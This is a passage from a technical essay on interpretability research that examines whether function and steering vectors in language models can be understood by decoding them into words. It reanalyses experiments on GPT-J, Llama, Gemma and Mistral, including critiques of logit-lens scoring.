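The original function vector also solves the all-token problem exactly, with a KL divergence of zero. The reported divergences are small but not zero, so the optimiser stopped before finding an exact match. The drop from 52% to 33% must come from this inexact match or from what the output step discards, so it doesn't show that function vectors contain something that scores over the vocabulary cannot represent.

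The rebuilding test can't refute Dar and colleagues' derivation, because the derivation uses the complete list of scores. But the test does count against the more practical hope that a person can read a short list of top words and know what the vector will do.

### Was the length right?

Normalisation discards a vector's length, as it did for Billa's decoded scores, so if v decodes exactly to the target distribution, 2v and 0.1v do too. Todd and colleagues' optimisation formula has no term for length, and they do not mention rescaling the rebuilt vectors to the length of the originals.

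Lengthening the vector doesn't change the decoded distribution, so an optimiser won't correct the length. For the same reason, each step of plain gradient descent is at right angles to the current vector and makes it slightly longer. The final length depends on where the search started and how many steps it took.

Length matters once the model adds the vector to a hidden state. A vector that is too short barely changes the hidden state, and one that is too long outweighs the information about the query. Some rebuilt vectors may have had nearly the right direction but failed because of their length. If so, testing them at a few different lengths would have shown it.

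LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, but this should be harmless because every later layer of GPT-J applies LayerNorm to its own input, which would remove the mean anyway.

The KL divergence is a poor guide to how well a rebuilt vector will work. The rebuilt capitals vector had the closest all-token match, with a divergence of 0.0019, but kept only about a third of the original's accuracy. The rebuilt antonym vector had a divergence seven times higher and kept 82%. Vector length could explain this pattern, as could errors that barely affect the divergence.

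Cross-entropy weights each token by its probability, so unlikely tokens barely affect it. If a large group of tokens shares 0.1% of the target probability and the rebuilt vector scores all of them two points too high, the divergence is only 0.0044 using natural logarithms. If the paper also uses natural logarithms, that is less than the divergence it reports for five of the six all-token matches. So even the vectors rebuilt from "all" tokens may be accurate mainly for the most likely ones.

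### Directions that barely affect the scores

Errors are also easy to miss in directions that the unembedding matrix hardly amplifies. If it amplifies one direction a hundred times less than another, the same error changes the scores a hundred times less, and plain gradient descent corrects it roughly ten thousand times more slowly. The optimiser can therefore match the scores closely while the rebuilt vector is still wrong in these directions.

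Entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small write to such directions, and Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in larger models, including Llama 2 7B. These neurons mostly change how confident the model is and rarely change which token it predicts, so they wouldn't by themselves make a model name a capital.

Other components respond to these directions before the output. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least in three Llama 2 models. Cancedda calls them dark, by analogy with dark matter. They make up 256 of the 5,120 dimensions in the 13-billion-parameter model.

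Cancedda first removed parts of what one early feed-forward block writes to the residual stream, starting with the "dark" directions, which the unembedding amplifies least. The model's predictions became much worse as soon as these were gone. When Cancedda kept the dark directions and instead removed other directions after layer 12, amounting to a quarter of the total, the average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

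The dark directions matter for attention. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Many heads direct the surplus to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the early feed-forward block marks the first token with a very large vector that lies almost entirely in the dark directions. Later heads can detect this vector, but it hardly changes the scores for the next word.

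A method that decodes hidden states into words would therefore miss one of the largest vectors in the model. But this doesn't show that function vectors work the same way. Researchers add function vectors at the last token of a prompt, whereas Cancedda found that the dark directions matter mainly at the first token. When Cancedda swapped hidden-state components between texts, which leaves the first token unchanged, the dark directions were no more important than others. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) notes that this work did not establish what the dark directions do at later tokens.

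A more direct test would remove the dark part of a function vector, restore the vector's length and add the result to the model. If accuracy stayed high, weakly amplified directions could not explain much of the shortfall in the rebuilding test.

A rebuilt vector can work without matching the original in every dimension. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 86–94% of the dimensions of a hidden state can change without a detectable effect on the measured outputs, so many different vectors can steer a model in the same way. The vectors that failed in the rebuilding test must have been wrong in the smaller set of directions that later layers respond to, or have had the wrong length.

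### The toy model with a later layer

A small extension of the toy model shows how two vectors can decode to the same words and still have different effects. The unembedding matrix stays the same, with the rows (2, 0, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2, 0) for "Rome" and (−1, −1, 0) for "dog". Now suppose that a later layer has a neuron that responds to the third coordinate, h₃. It computes

ReLU(h₃ − 1)

and adds that multiple of (0, 2, 0) to the residual stream. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so the neuron does nothing unless h₃ is greater than 1.

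When (1, 0, 3) is added to the hidden state (0, 0, 0), the neuron computes ReLU(3 − 1) = 2 and adds (0, 4, 0). The final state is (1, 4, 3), which scores 2 for Paris, 8 for Rome and −5 for dog, so the model predicts "Rome". The vector (1, 0, 0) has the same decoded scores as (1, 0, 3), but it doesn't activate the neuron, so the model predicts "Paris".

Including normalisation in the decoding step separates these two vectors, but other vectors still match (1, 0, 3):

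| Added vector | Decoded scores (Paris, Rome, dog) | Decoded probability of Paris, with normalisation | Neuron adds | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 3) | 2, 0, −1 | 65% | (0, 4, 0) | Rome |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2, 0, −1 | 96% | nothing | Paris |
| (1, 0, −3) | 2, 0, −1 | 65% | nothing | Paris |
| (⅓, 0, 1) | 0.67, 0, −0.33 | 65% | nothing | Paris |

The vectors (1, 0, −3) and (⅓, 0, 1) have the same normalised distribution over tokens as (1, 0, 3), so either would be a perfect solution for an optimiser trying to rebuild (1, 0, 3) from that distribution. But neither makes the model predict "Rome". The first has the wrong sign in its third component, which doesn't affect W_U's output, and the second points in the right direction but is only a third as long.

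The toy model exaggerates the problem, since a real unembedding matrix rarely ignores a direction completely. But it shows why "Paris" can be an accurate reading of (1, 0, 3) and a wrong prediction of what the vector does. The scores give the vector's direct effect correctly, but the later neuron adds a larger effect in favour of another word.

### The same test on reasoning steps

Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *AlgoTrace*, repeated the top-100 test with vectors for steps in reasoning. They gave Microsoft's Phi-4 travelling-salesperson problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities. They clustered the model's hidden states and identified what the model was doing in some of the clusters, such as choosing the nearest city or comparing routes. For each of these behaviours, they extracted a vector in much the same way as a function vector. They then added the vectors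 while Phi-4 worked on a problem and measured how often, or how early, the corresponding behaviour appeared.

The researchers also added each vector at the end of the residual stream, just before the unembedding, at strengths from 0.5 to 1,000. There it can only raise the scores of its own decoded tokens. They report how much larger the effect was when they added the vector in an earlier layer. The third column below is the full effect minus this difference. All figures are changes from the model's normal behaviour. For the two rows about timing, a negative number means the behaviour came earlier.

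| Behaviour | Original vector, earlier layer | Original vector, just before unembedding | Vector rebuilt from top 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nearest-city routes | +56% | +23% | +21% |
| Number of different routes | +144% | +70% | +62% |
| Start of distance calculation | −87% | −42% | −72% |
| Start of final answer | −82% | −18% | −16% |
| Words about checking | +707% | +190% | +72% |
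| Words about comparing | +1,104% | +44% | +2,459% |

In five of the six cases, the rebuilt vector had a smaller effect than the original, which agrees with the results for GPT-J. For nearest-city routes, different routes and the final answer, the rebuilt vector had about the same effect as the original added just before the unembedding. For these behaviours, the top tokens may preserve little more than the original's direct effect.

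The comparison probably favours the original vectors somewhat. Lippl and colleagues report their best result across several strengths and six layers, but there is only one position just before the unembedding. They also don't say whether they searched for the best strength and layer for the rebuilt vectors.

The last row is the exception. The vector rebuilt from 100 tokens increased the number of comparison words Phi-4 wrote by more than twice as much as the original did. Lippl and colleagues infer that the top tokens capture this vector's effect. Yet adding the original just before the unembedding raised the count by only 44%, so directly promoting its decoded words seems to account for little of the change. The researchers did not test the rebuilt vector there, and its direct effect could be stronger. Still, the gap is so large that later layers probably produced most of the increase, even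 though 100 tokens were enough to specify the vector they responded to.

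## Does a function vector push the same words whatever the query?

A function vector is the same on every prompt, so its direct effect raises the same words by the same amounts, leaving normalisation aside. Todd and colleagues tested whether its total effect is also the same by adding function vectors to GPT-J, running the model to the end, and recording how much each token's log probability changed.

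### What rises for South Africa and for Syria

These are four of their six example queries. The last column shows what happened to the top five tokens that the vector decodes to.

| Task and query | Tokens that rose most, in order | Their rise | Decoded tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of South Africa | Pret, Johannes, Dur, Cape, Kimber | +4.7 to +3.7 | Bangkok +0.3, London +1.3, Madrid +0.2, Moscow +1.1, Paris +1.0 |
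| Capital of Syria | Damascus, Tart, Raqqa, Dam, Aleppo | +4.9 to +3.8 | Bangkok +1.3, London +2.2, Madrid +2.1, Moscow +2.1, Paris +2.1 |
| Antonym of "temporary" | perpetual, definitive, everlasting, permanent | +4.4 to +3.7 | counterpart +1.3, destroy +0.5, lesser +0.9, negate +0.4, wrong −0.8 |
| French for "wolf" | lou, ours, chau, dé, Lou | +6.3 to +5.7 | embr +2.4, è +1.6, masc −0.6, two symbols −0.9 and −1.4 |

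"Pret" is the first piece of "Pretoria". With natural logarithms, its rise of 4.7 makes it about 110 times as probable, while London's rise of 1.3 makes it less than four times as probable. The other tokens on the South African list begin the names of cities such as Johannesburg, Durban and Kimberley. A reader might guess from the promoted tokens alone that the task was to name any city in the country, but would guess from the decoded tokens alone that it was to name capitals, though of the wrong countries.

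GPT-J's top answer to the "wolf" query is wrong even with the vector added, but "lou", which begins the correct answer "loup", rises more than any other token. The token that rises second most, "ours", is French for "bear". This query still counts as a failure in the accuracy score, so accuracy understates the vector's effect.

A fixed boost to all capitals explains these results less easily than it explains the vector's accuracy. Such a boost, the likely explanation for Merullo and colleagues' late-layer update, can also produce different answers on different prompts. But it would raise "Pretoria" by the same amount on every prompt, and likewise "Damascus", so only their starting scores would differ between prompts.

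The table is enough to test this if its lists rank the whole vocabulary. On the South Africa query, "Damascus" isn't among the top five, so it rose by at most 3.7, at least 1.0 less than "Pret". On the Syria query, "Pret" rose by at most 3.8, at least 1.1 less than "Damascus". The vector therefore favoured "Pret" on the first query and "Damascus" on the second, whereas a fixed boost would have changed the gap between the two tokens equally on both.

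Some of the effect looks like a fixed boost. London gained slightly more than Moscow and Paris on both queries, and about one point more than Bangkok, though Madrid is an exception. The vector may give famous capitals a small general push and cities in the country the prompt names a much larger one.

The evidence is thin, though. Todd and colleagues present six example queries from three tasks and don't report averages. The first column lists the tokens that rose most, so its rises will be larger than those in almost any other list. Which tokens appear there is therefore more informative than the size of the gap between the columns. The table also doesn't give starting probabilities, so a token may have risen a hundredfold and still be unlikely. A full measurement would compare, for each query, the rise of its correct answer with the rise of the correct answers to all the other queries.

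### Can a fixed offset go round in a circle?

Todd and colleagues use antonyms to argue that function vectors are not offsets between word embeddings. If adding an offset v turned "big" into "small", and adding it again turned "small" back into "big", then 2v would have to equal 0. By the same reasoning, an offset that moved each day of the week to the next would have to satisfy 7v = 0, and one for months 12v = 0.

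To test longer cycles, the researchers built two tasks, next-item and previous-item, from days, months, letters and numbers. They give these examples for GPT-J, with the vectors added at layer 9:

| Query | No vector | Next-item vector | Previous-item vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Sunday |
| December | December | January | November |
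| January | January | February | December |
| z | z | a | y |
| seven | eight | eight | six |
| 21 | I don't know | 22 | 20 |

Every answer with a vector is correct, including those that wrap around from December to January or from "z" to "a". But these examples were selected, so they don't show how often the vectors succeed at wrapping around. The overall accuracy figures don't show this either, because they mix cycles with sequences that never do so, such as numbers and Roman numerals.

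Going backwards is also harder for the models. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently extracted similar vectors in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. In GPT-J, these vectors scored 100% for the next letter of the alphabet and 36% for the previous one. Most of that failure comes from the model itself, which reached only 42% on the previous letter with the examples in its prompt.

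The argument holds in most cases even though a model only has to give the right word the highest score, so big + v needn't equal "small" exactly. A fixed boost changes the gap between any two words' scores by the same amount on every prompt. If GPT-J alone scores the query above the right answer, as it usually does in the table, then the boost must raise February's score more than January's, March's more than February's, and so on up to December. It must also raise January's score more than December's, which is impossible.

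The exception is a prompt where the model already ranks the right answer above the query word, and only some unrelated token ranks higher. A fixed boost to both words could then be enough to put the answer first. "Monday" is an even easier case, since GPT-J answers "Tuesday" without any help.

### What the cyclic argument leaves open

The cyclic argument rules out a constant offset and, in most cases, any fixed boost to the output scores. It doesn't rule out later components mapping words to other words. A toy model with two neurons in a later layer shows how such a mapping could work. Let "big" be (1, 0, 0) and "small" be (0, 1, 0) in both the embedding and the unembedding, and let v be (0, 0, 1).

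| Neuron | Activation | What it adds at activation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(h₁ + h₃ − 1) | (0, 3, 0) |
| B | ReLU(h₂ + h₃ − 1) | (3, 0, 0) |

Without v, neither neuron responds to either word. Adding v to "big" gives (1, 0, 1), which activates neuron A and leads to (1, 3, 1), so the model answers "small". Adding v to "small" activates neuron B instead, and the model answers "big". The same vector v, which scores zero for both words, therefore leads to different answers depending on the query.

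Both neurons are easy to describe in words, since A turns "big" into "small" and B does the reverse. So Dar and colleagues could still be right that a model's weights work on words, even though decoding v would tell us nothing. Real models have components that could do what these neurons do, such as the heads Elhelo and Geva found whose decoded tables map words to their antonyms. The post *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* looks for such heads by replacing each head's output with its average and measuring how much worse the model gets at completing pairs such as "hot cold".

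Some two-way tasks do defeat these vectors. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, combined tasks with their inverses, so that a prompt might contain both "a → A" and "B → b". They compared Llama-7B's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt to its accuracy with a vector taken from such a prompt:

| Two-way task | Examples in prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|
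| Lower and upper case | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 54% | 35% |
| Singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

The vectors worked well for each direction of the case task separately (91% and 99%). On the combined task, they led to the right letter but not reliably to the right case.

Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like a single worked example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer, one example lets the model apply only a rank-one matrix W, which sends every input to a multiple of the same vector. Suppose W swaps two word vectors x and y, so that y = Wx and x = Wy. Then x and y lie on the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W again gives x = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. W can therefore swap two word vectors only if they are identical or one is the negative of the other.

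They explain the success with antonyms by treating them as negations, but this is strained because word embeddings often place antonyms close together. Taken literally, the theory also rules out too much. A rank-one matrix couldn't send France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo unless the two capitals lay on the same line, and it couldn't produce seven different days. The simplified transformer has no stored knowledge of countries or weekdays, while a function vector may work by drawing on knowledge already stored in a trained model. The failures with upper and lower case still show that a vector can't stand in for every rule that a model can follow from examples.

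### Why does the effect disappear in late layers?

Function vectors work best when added in early or middle layers. Accuracy falls to nearly zero about two thirds of the way through the network. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the drop comes after layer 48 of 80 and is sharper than in smaller models. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) also describes task vectors as strongest in the middle layers.

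Todd and colleagues argue that a word offset wouldn't behave this way, because the residual stream would carry it to the output from any layer. They contrast this behavior with that of Merullo and colleagues' update, which works best in late layers. The contrast may be less sharp, because a later page from Todd's laboratory, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, describes those late-layer vectors as function vectors too.

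Late insertion might fail because the vector is too weak, whatever words it pushes. If hidden states grow in magnitude with depth, the same vector makes up a smaller part of a later state. Function vectors can indeed be too weak. *Steering off Course* multiplied them by factors from 0.5 to 64 and also varied the number of attention heads used to build them. The vectors reached at least 90% of the accuracy that five examples give in 20% of the model and task combinations with default settings, and in 52% with the best settings tried. These figures use the best layer for each combination, so they don't show whether a stronger vector would work at a late layer.

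Normalisation can also block a vector at a particular layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that trained steering vectors in one Qwen model did worse at layers 23 and 24 than at neighbouring layers. Inserting the layer-24 vector just after the next layer's input normalisation, instead of before it, closed the gap.

Even if scale or input normalisation explains the drop, a function vector must do more than boost words directly. The direct effect depends on the vector's size relative to the final hidden state, which is the same whichever layer the vector is added at. A vector that worked at layer 9 only by boosting words would therefore work just as well at layer 25. Scale and input normalisation change how later layers respond to the vector, so they can explain the drop only if that response was producing the effect.

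However, later layers could amplify the vector without changing its direction. The vector would then promote its own decoded words more strongly and would still work better when added early, so the late-layer drop can't rule this out. The South Africa and Syria examples count against it, because the decoded capitals rose much less than cities in the right country.

A better test would rescale the vector at every layer and record which words it promotes. *From Stories to Features* (2026) uses a suitable rule for other steering vectors:

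added vector = α · (average length of hidden states at layer ℓ) · v / ‖v‖

The same α then gives the same relative strength at every layer. That experiment steered only at the middle third of each model's layers, so it doesn't cover the layers where function vectors fail.

Todd and colleagues go further and conclude that the vectors trigger nonlinear computations. The drop alone doesn't show this, since later layers could also transform the vector linearly, by multiplying it by a matrix. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trained task vectors directly and found that later layers transform them in a largely linear way, mostly rotating vectors added early and stretching vectors added late. The vectors act mainly through what attention heads write to the residual stream, and a few heads account for most of the effect.

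But if later layers multiplied the vector by the same matrix on every prompt, the vector would still promote the same words for every query. The matrix could turn a vector that decodes to nonsense into one that promotes French words, but it couldn't make the vector promote "Pret" for South Africa and "Damascus" for Syria. So at least part of the effect must come from the model combining the vector with the query.

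### Does naming a task explain how the model does it?

Hendel and colleagues found vectors that decode to a description of the task. Their prompts give examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" and end with an unrelated query and an arrow. They take the hidden state at the last arrow after a middle layer and call it a task vector. They then run the model on a new query without examples and replace the hidden state at the arrow with the task vector. Todd and colleagues instead add their vector to the hidden state.

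Across 18 tasks and seven models, inserting a function vector achieved about 80–90% of the accuracy of prompting with examples. The vector can also override examples of another task. When the prompt showed verbs changing to the past tense and the researchers inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

In LLaMA 13B, some of the decoded words name the task although they never appeared in the prompt. Here are some of the words among the top 20 for each vector, with the model's accuracy:

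| Model and task | Some of the decoded words | With vector | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, previous letter | alphabet, preceding | 34% | 50% |
| LLaMA 13B, French to English | English, translate, equivalent | 54% | 72% |
| GPT-J, French to English | other, name, the, true | 66% | 76% |
| Pythia 12B, French to English | in, and, m, d | 68% | 80% |
| LLaMA 13B, capitals | Paris, capital, cities | 84% | 86% |
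| Pythia 12B, capitals | the, in, a, C | 58% | 82% |

Words that name the task don't guarantee that the vector will work well. For translation from French, the vector whose words include "translate" kept the smallest share of its model's accuracy. For capitals, the vector with the clearer words did better. Six cases from three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a vector can make a model translate even when the vector itself decodes to filler.

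A reader who saw "alphabet" and "preceding" could guess what task LLaMA 13B would attempt on a new letter. The words are therefore more useful for prediction than a list of possible answers would be. But the direct effect of raising "preceding" is to make the model more likely to write that word. To write "b" when given "c", the model needs later layers that use both the vector and the query.

Perhaps those layers respond to the part of the vector that decodes to the task's name, much as they would to an instruction in the prompt. If so, another vector that decodes to the same words should also work. The antonym function vector, whose decoded words suggest reversal, provides a partial test. A version rebuilt from its top 100 tokens failed, though possibly because of the rebuilt vector's length.

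Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) found a closer link between naming a relation and performing it. They fine-tuned function vectors on about 20 word pairs per relation. With the new vectors, the model completed word pairs more accurately, and words for the relation were easier to decode from the vectors. The model may use the part of the vector that names the relation, or fine-tuning may have removed noise that interfered with both the task and the decoding. Removing only the part that decodes to the relation's name and measuring accuracy again would help distinguish these explanations.

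## Can a vector steer a model to an answer that cannot be read from its layers?

*Steerable but Not Decodable*, which Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf released in April 2026, reports that a function vector can sometimes steer a model to an answer that the logit lens doesn't show at any layer. In the most striking case, a vector made Llama-3.1-8B name the right capital for 88% of countries, while the logit lens showed the capital for at most 5.6% of them at any layer. The vector itself need not contain the answer, because later layers can combine it with the query. But the answer has to form somewhere before the output, so the logit lens might be expected to show it in those later layers.

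### How Nadaf compared steering with reading

Nadaf tested six models on 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, translation into Spanish, plurals, the colours of objects and the first letters of words. Each task had 60 to 95 inputs and eight prompt templates, such as "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =". The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

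For each task, template and layer, Nadaf averaged the hidden states at the last token over prompts with correct examples and subtracted the average over prompts with incorrect examples:

v_ℓ = mean h_ℓ (correct examples) − mean h_ℓ (incorrect examples)

Nadaf multiplied this vector by a strength between 0.5 and 5, added it to the model on prompts without examples, and reported the best result over all layers and strengths. An answer counted as correct if it appeared in the next few tokens the model wrote, usually five.

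For the readings, Nadaf ran the models without the vector and applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt. The lens succeeded on an input if the first token of the answer was among its top ten. A task counted as steerable in a model if steering gave the right answer for more than 10% of inputs, and as decodable if the lens found the answer for more than 10% at some layer. These are the counts for all 72 combinations of a task and a model:

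| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

These are the ten cases where steering worked and the lens failed. Nadaf had predicted the opposite pattern, in which answers could be read with the lens but not produced by steering. The steered accuracy is for the best of the eight templates.

| Model | Task | Accuracy without vector | Best logit-lens reading | Accuracy with vector |
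|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | capitals | 8% | 5.6% | 88% |
| Llama, base | first letters | 17% | 0.0% | 46% |
| Llama, base | categories ("a dog is a type of") | 4% | 2.3% | 40% |
| Llama, base | colours | 3% | 2.4% | 48% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | first letters | 27% | 4.7% | 96% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | first letters | 41% | 8.1% | 100% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | colours | 6% | 5.9% | 90% |
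| Mistral, instruction-tuned | capitals | 2% | 5.6% | 54% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | colours | 2% | 7.1% | 88% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | synonyms | 9% | 9.1% | 44% |

The vectors also work on templates other than the one they came from. In the base Llama model, antonym vectors averaged 73.8% accuracy on their own templates and 74.4% on the others, although accuracy for Spanish translation vectors fell from 83.3% to 65.6%. Nadaf tested whether a vector transfers better to a template whose own vector points in a similar direction. Beyond the effect of the task, similarity of direction explained at most 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. Decoding with normalisation depends only on a vector's direction, so this result is one more reason to doubt that decoded words could predict how well a vector will work.

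### The lens read the model without the vector

The lens readings and the steered answers come from different runs. In seven of the ten cases, the unsteered model gave the right answer at most 9% of the time, so there is little reason to expect the answer in its hidden states. Without the vector, the base Llama model named the capital for 8% of countries, which roughly agrees with the 5.6% for which the lens found it. Adding the vector made the model do a task it wasn't doing before.

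Billa's results in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* are consistent with this. Across five kinds of question, the lens found the answer for 47–95% of the prompts that Gemma 2 2B answered correctly and for 0–17% of those it got wrong. Low readings are therefore normal on prompts that a model gets wrong.

A low lens reading from an unsteered run can't show that a vector works by a route the lens can't detect. Testing that requires applying the lens after adding the vector. Nadaf did this too, but the results reveal a problem with the scoring.

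### Answers that the model writes but the lens doesn't find

The first-letter task, which accounts for three of the ten cases, shows the problem most clearly. Without any vector, the instruction-tuned Gemma model gave the right letter 41% of the time, but the logit lens ranked that letter in its top ten for at most 8.1% of words at any layer. The two scores must measure different things, because at the last layer the logit lens is the model's own output step, where the token the model writes next must rank first.

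The appendices of *Steerable but Not Decodable* suggest two reasons. The lens readings are for the token "A" without a space before it, but after "The first letter of apple is" a model would normally write the token that includes the space. The steering score checks whether the answer appears anywhere in three generated tokens, which is a very easy test for a single letter. If the check ignores capitals, a model that repeated "apple" would be scored as correct for "A". So the readings for this task are probably too low, and the steered accuracies may be too high.

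The capitals case has a similar problem. After adding the vector at layer 4 of the base Llama model, Nadaf applied the lens to all later layers. The capital's first token was in the top ten for at most 7.8% of countries, although the steered model named the capital for 88%. Nadaf takes this as a sign that the vector steers the output without leaving a trace that the lens can detect. But the later layers appear to include the last one, where the lens's top ten are the model's ten most likely next tokens. If so, for at least 80% of countries, the model wrote the capital even though the token Nadaf looked for was not among the ten most likely.

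The capital may have come a few tokens later, for example after a line break or the words "the city of". The lens would then have to be applied at the position just before the capital. Or Nadaf may have checked for the wrong token. Nadaf encoded each answer with and without a leading space and used whichever version gave "a valid first token", but for a word such as "Paris" both versions may be valid. The paper also doesn't give the steering strength used for the readings, so it may have differed between the two measurements.

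The capitals reading looks too low even without steering. A model with eight billion parameters should have "Paris" among its ten most likely continuations of "The capital of France is". The base Gemma model's reading on the same task was 93.3%.

Billa found a related problem in some models, where the logit lens's score dropped to almost zero at the last layer. The logit lens scored 0.2% at that layer on geography questions in a Qwen model, while a tuned lens scored 57.6%. Billa attributes this to a mismatch in normalisation, but there should be no mismatch at the last layer, because that is where the model applies its final normalisation. Some software libraries return the last hidden state already normalised, and normalising it again would distort the reading. Neither paper reports the simplest check, which is whether the lens at the last layer gives the same next token as the model.

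### Recounting the results

The paper's own figures contradict Nadaf's further claim that steering accuracy meets or exceeds the lens reading "for every task on every model". The reading is higher in 12 of the 72 combinations and equal in two. Six of the 12 involve reversing a phrase's sentiment. The other six are all from Mistral, where the base model had a reading of 100% for Spanish translation and a steered accuracy of 92%. A gap in either direction doesn't mean very much, because the reading only requires the first token of an answer to be in the top ten, which is much easier than writing the whole answer, as steering requires.

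The sentiment task was also read differently. The opposite of a positive phrase can begin with almost any word, so Nadaf checked whether the hidden state pointed towards negative or positive words. Guessing between these two options would be right about half the time, well above the 10% threshold. One of the three cases labelled decodable but not steerable is this task in the base Mistral model, where the reading was right 41.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

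The threshold for steering is also low, because it doesn't account for the model's accuracy without the vector. In 42 of the 72 combinations, the unsteered model already answers more than 10% of inputs correctly. The 58 therefore include tasks that would count as steerable even if the vector had no effect.

The paper defines a task as steerable if its average accuracy over the eight templates is above 10%. But the published counts match the accuracy for the best template. Using the averages gives a different table:

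| | Published count | Count using average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steerable and decodable | 58 | 53 |
| Steerable only | 10 | 9 |
| Decodable only | 3 | 8 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 |

The published version may be the fairer comparison, since the readings also seem to come from a single template. For example, the 5.6% figure for capitals matches 5 of the 90 countries. The choice of comparison hardly changes the number of steerable-only cases, but it does affect whether decodable-only cases are nearly absent, as the conference abstract emphasises.

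The revised paper also reports 14 steerable-only cases when it tests a tuned lens, which closes the gap in one, but ten when it tests a more powerful probe, which closes it in five. The sentiment task probably explains the difference. If Nadaf scored that task by first token for the tuned-lens comparison, it would change from decodable to undecodable in most models. Reclassifying four steerable cases and one unsteerable case in this way gives exactly the counts in that comparison. Four of the 14 steerable-only cases would then come from a measure that Nadaf elsewhere calls "uninformative" for this task.

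### Can a better decoder find the missing answers?

Nadaf's tuned lens is much more limited than the original. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its own factor and adds a constant, so unlike the matrix in the earlier toy example, it can't move information from one coordinate to another. Nadaf trained it on about 8,000 hidden states from the task prompts. It closed only one of the 14 gaps, raising the first-letter reading in the instruction-tuned Llama model from 4.7% to 12.8%, which is above the threshold.

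The failure of such a restricted lens is a weaker negative result than the failure of a more flexible one would be, because a more flexible decoder might still succeed where a weak one fails. Nadaf argues the opposite. Billa trained tuned lenses on 100 million tokens of web text, which raised the geography reading from 26% to 70% at one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

For the nonlinear check, Nadaf trained a small neural network on 80% of a task's inputs to predict the answer's first token from a hidden state, then tested it on the rest. Such a network can score well just by learning which answers are common, so Nadaf also trained an identical control network with the answers shuffled among the inputs. A gap counted as closed if the first network had the answer in its top ten for at least 10% of test prompts and beat the control by at least five percentage points.

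This closed five of the ten gaps. The clearest case was first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, where the probe scored 91% and the control 35%. In the base Llama model, the probe scored 44% on categories and the control 18%. These results suggest that the unsteered hidden states contain information about some of the answers in a form the logit lens misses.

The five remaining gaps don't show that the answer is absent from the layers, because the probe can miss answers that the logit lens detects. The probe learns its output weights from scratch, so it can't learn to predict a token that never appeared as an answer in its training data. On plurals in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the logit lens scored 90% and the probe scored zero. The probe may have failed for the same reason on synonyms in Mistral, one of the five remaining gaps.

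Three of the other open gaps are on the colour task, which has only about eight common colours, so a top-ten list can hold all of them. The real probes scored 82–88% and the controls 88–99%, so this test could hardly have detected colour information even if there was plenty of it. The colour results are therefore weak evidence, though Nadaf presents them as the strongest form of the finding. The last gap, first letters in the base Llama model, was 33% against 31%.

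The weakness also casts doubt on one of the closed gaps. For capitals in the base Llama model, the probe did best at layer 2, where it scored 40% and the control scored 13%. Nadaf concludes that the model holds information about capitals from its earliest layers. But the test set had only about 18 countries, and few of their capitals could have been answers in the training set. The probe could succeed only on capitals whose first token also begins another capital, such as "San" in San José and San Salvador.

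### Does steering leave a trace in Mistral but not in Llama?

When Nadaf applied the lens after steering, the results appeared to differ by model family. In the base Llama model, the readings stayed below 8% for capitals and at 3.5% for first letters. Nadaf also reports little change in Gemma for the tasks that could be steered but not decoded. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the reading for colours rose from 1.2% to 91.8% with one template.

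Nadaf proposes two mechanisms based on this. In Mistral, the vector would lead to an answer represented in directions that the unembedding matrix decodes. In Llama and Gemma, it would change which tokens the attention heads attend to, or which feed-forward neurons activate, without making the answer readable with the lens.

A vector may well act through attention in one model and through feed-forward blocks in another. Either way, the final hidden state has to give the answer a high score before the model can write it. Low readings at the last layer therefore point to a problem with the scoring, though low readings in middle layers could support the hypothesis.

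The difference between model families partly reflects differences between tasks. On capitals, steering raised readability in the instruction-tuned Mistral model by only 7.8 percentage points, no more than one would expect from the Llama results. The revised paper acknowledges that tasks vary within Mistral and describes the division between families as a general pattern. In the base Llama model, tasks with larger gains in readability also had higher steering accuracy, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 12 tasks, which suggests that steering does leave some trace in Llama.

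Mistral's high readings may have a scoring problem of their own. Billa found that Mistral's tokenizer splits a digit into a space marker and the digit itself, so code that looked for the first token found only the marker. If this happened with some of Nadaf's answers, the lens would score well whenever the model was likely to write a space. This might explain why the reading for Spanish translation was 100% in the unsteered base model, which translates only 76% of the words correctly with five examples in the prompt. But the gap could also arise because the first piece of a Spanish word is easier to predict than the whole word. Listing the tokens that the lens counted as correct would show whether they were space markers.

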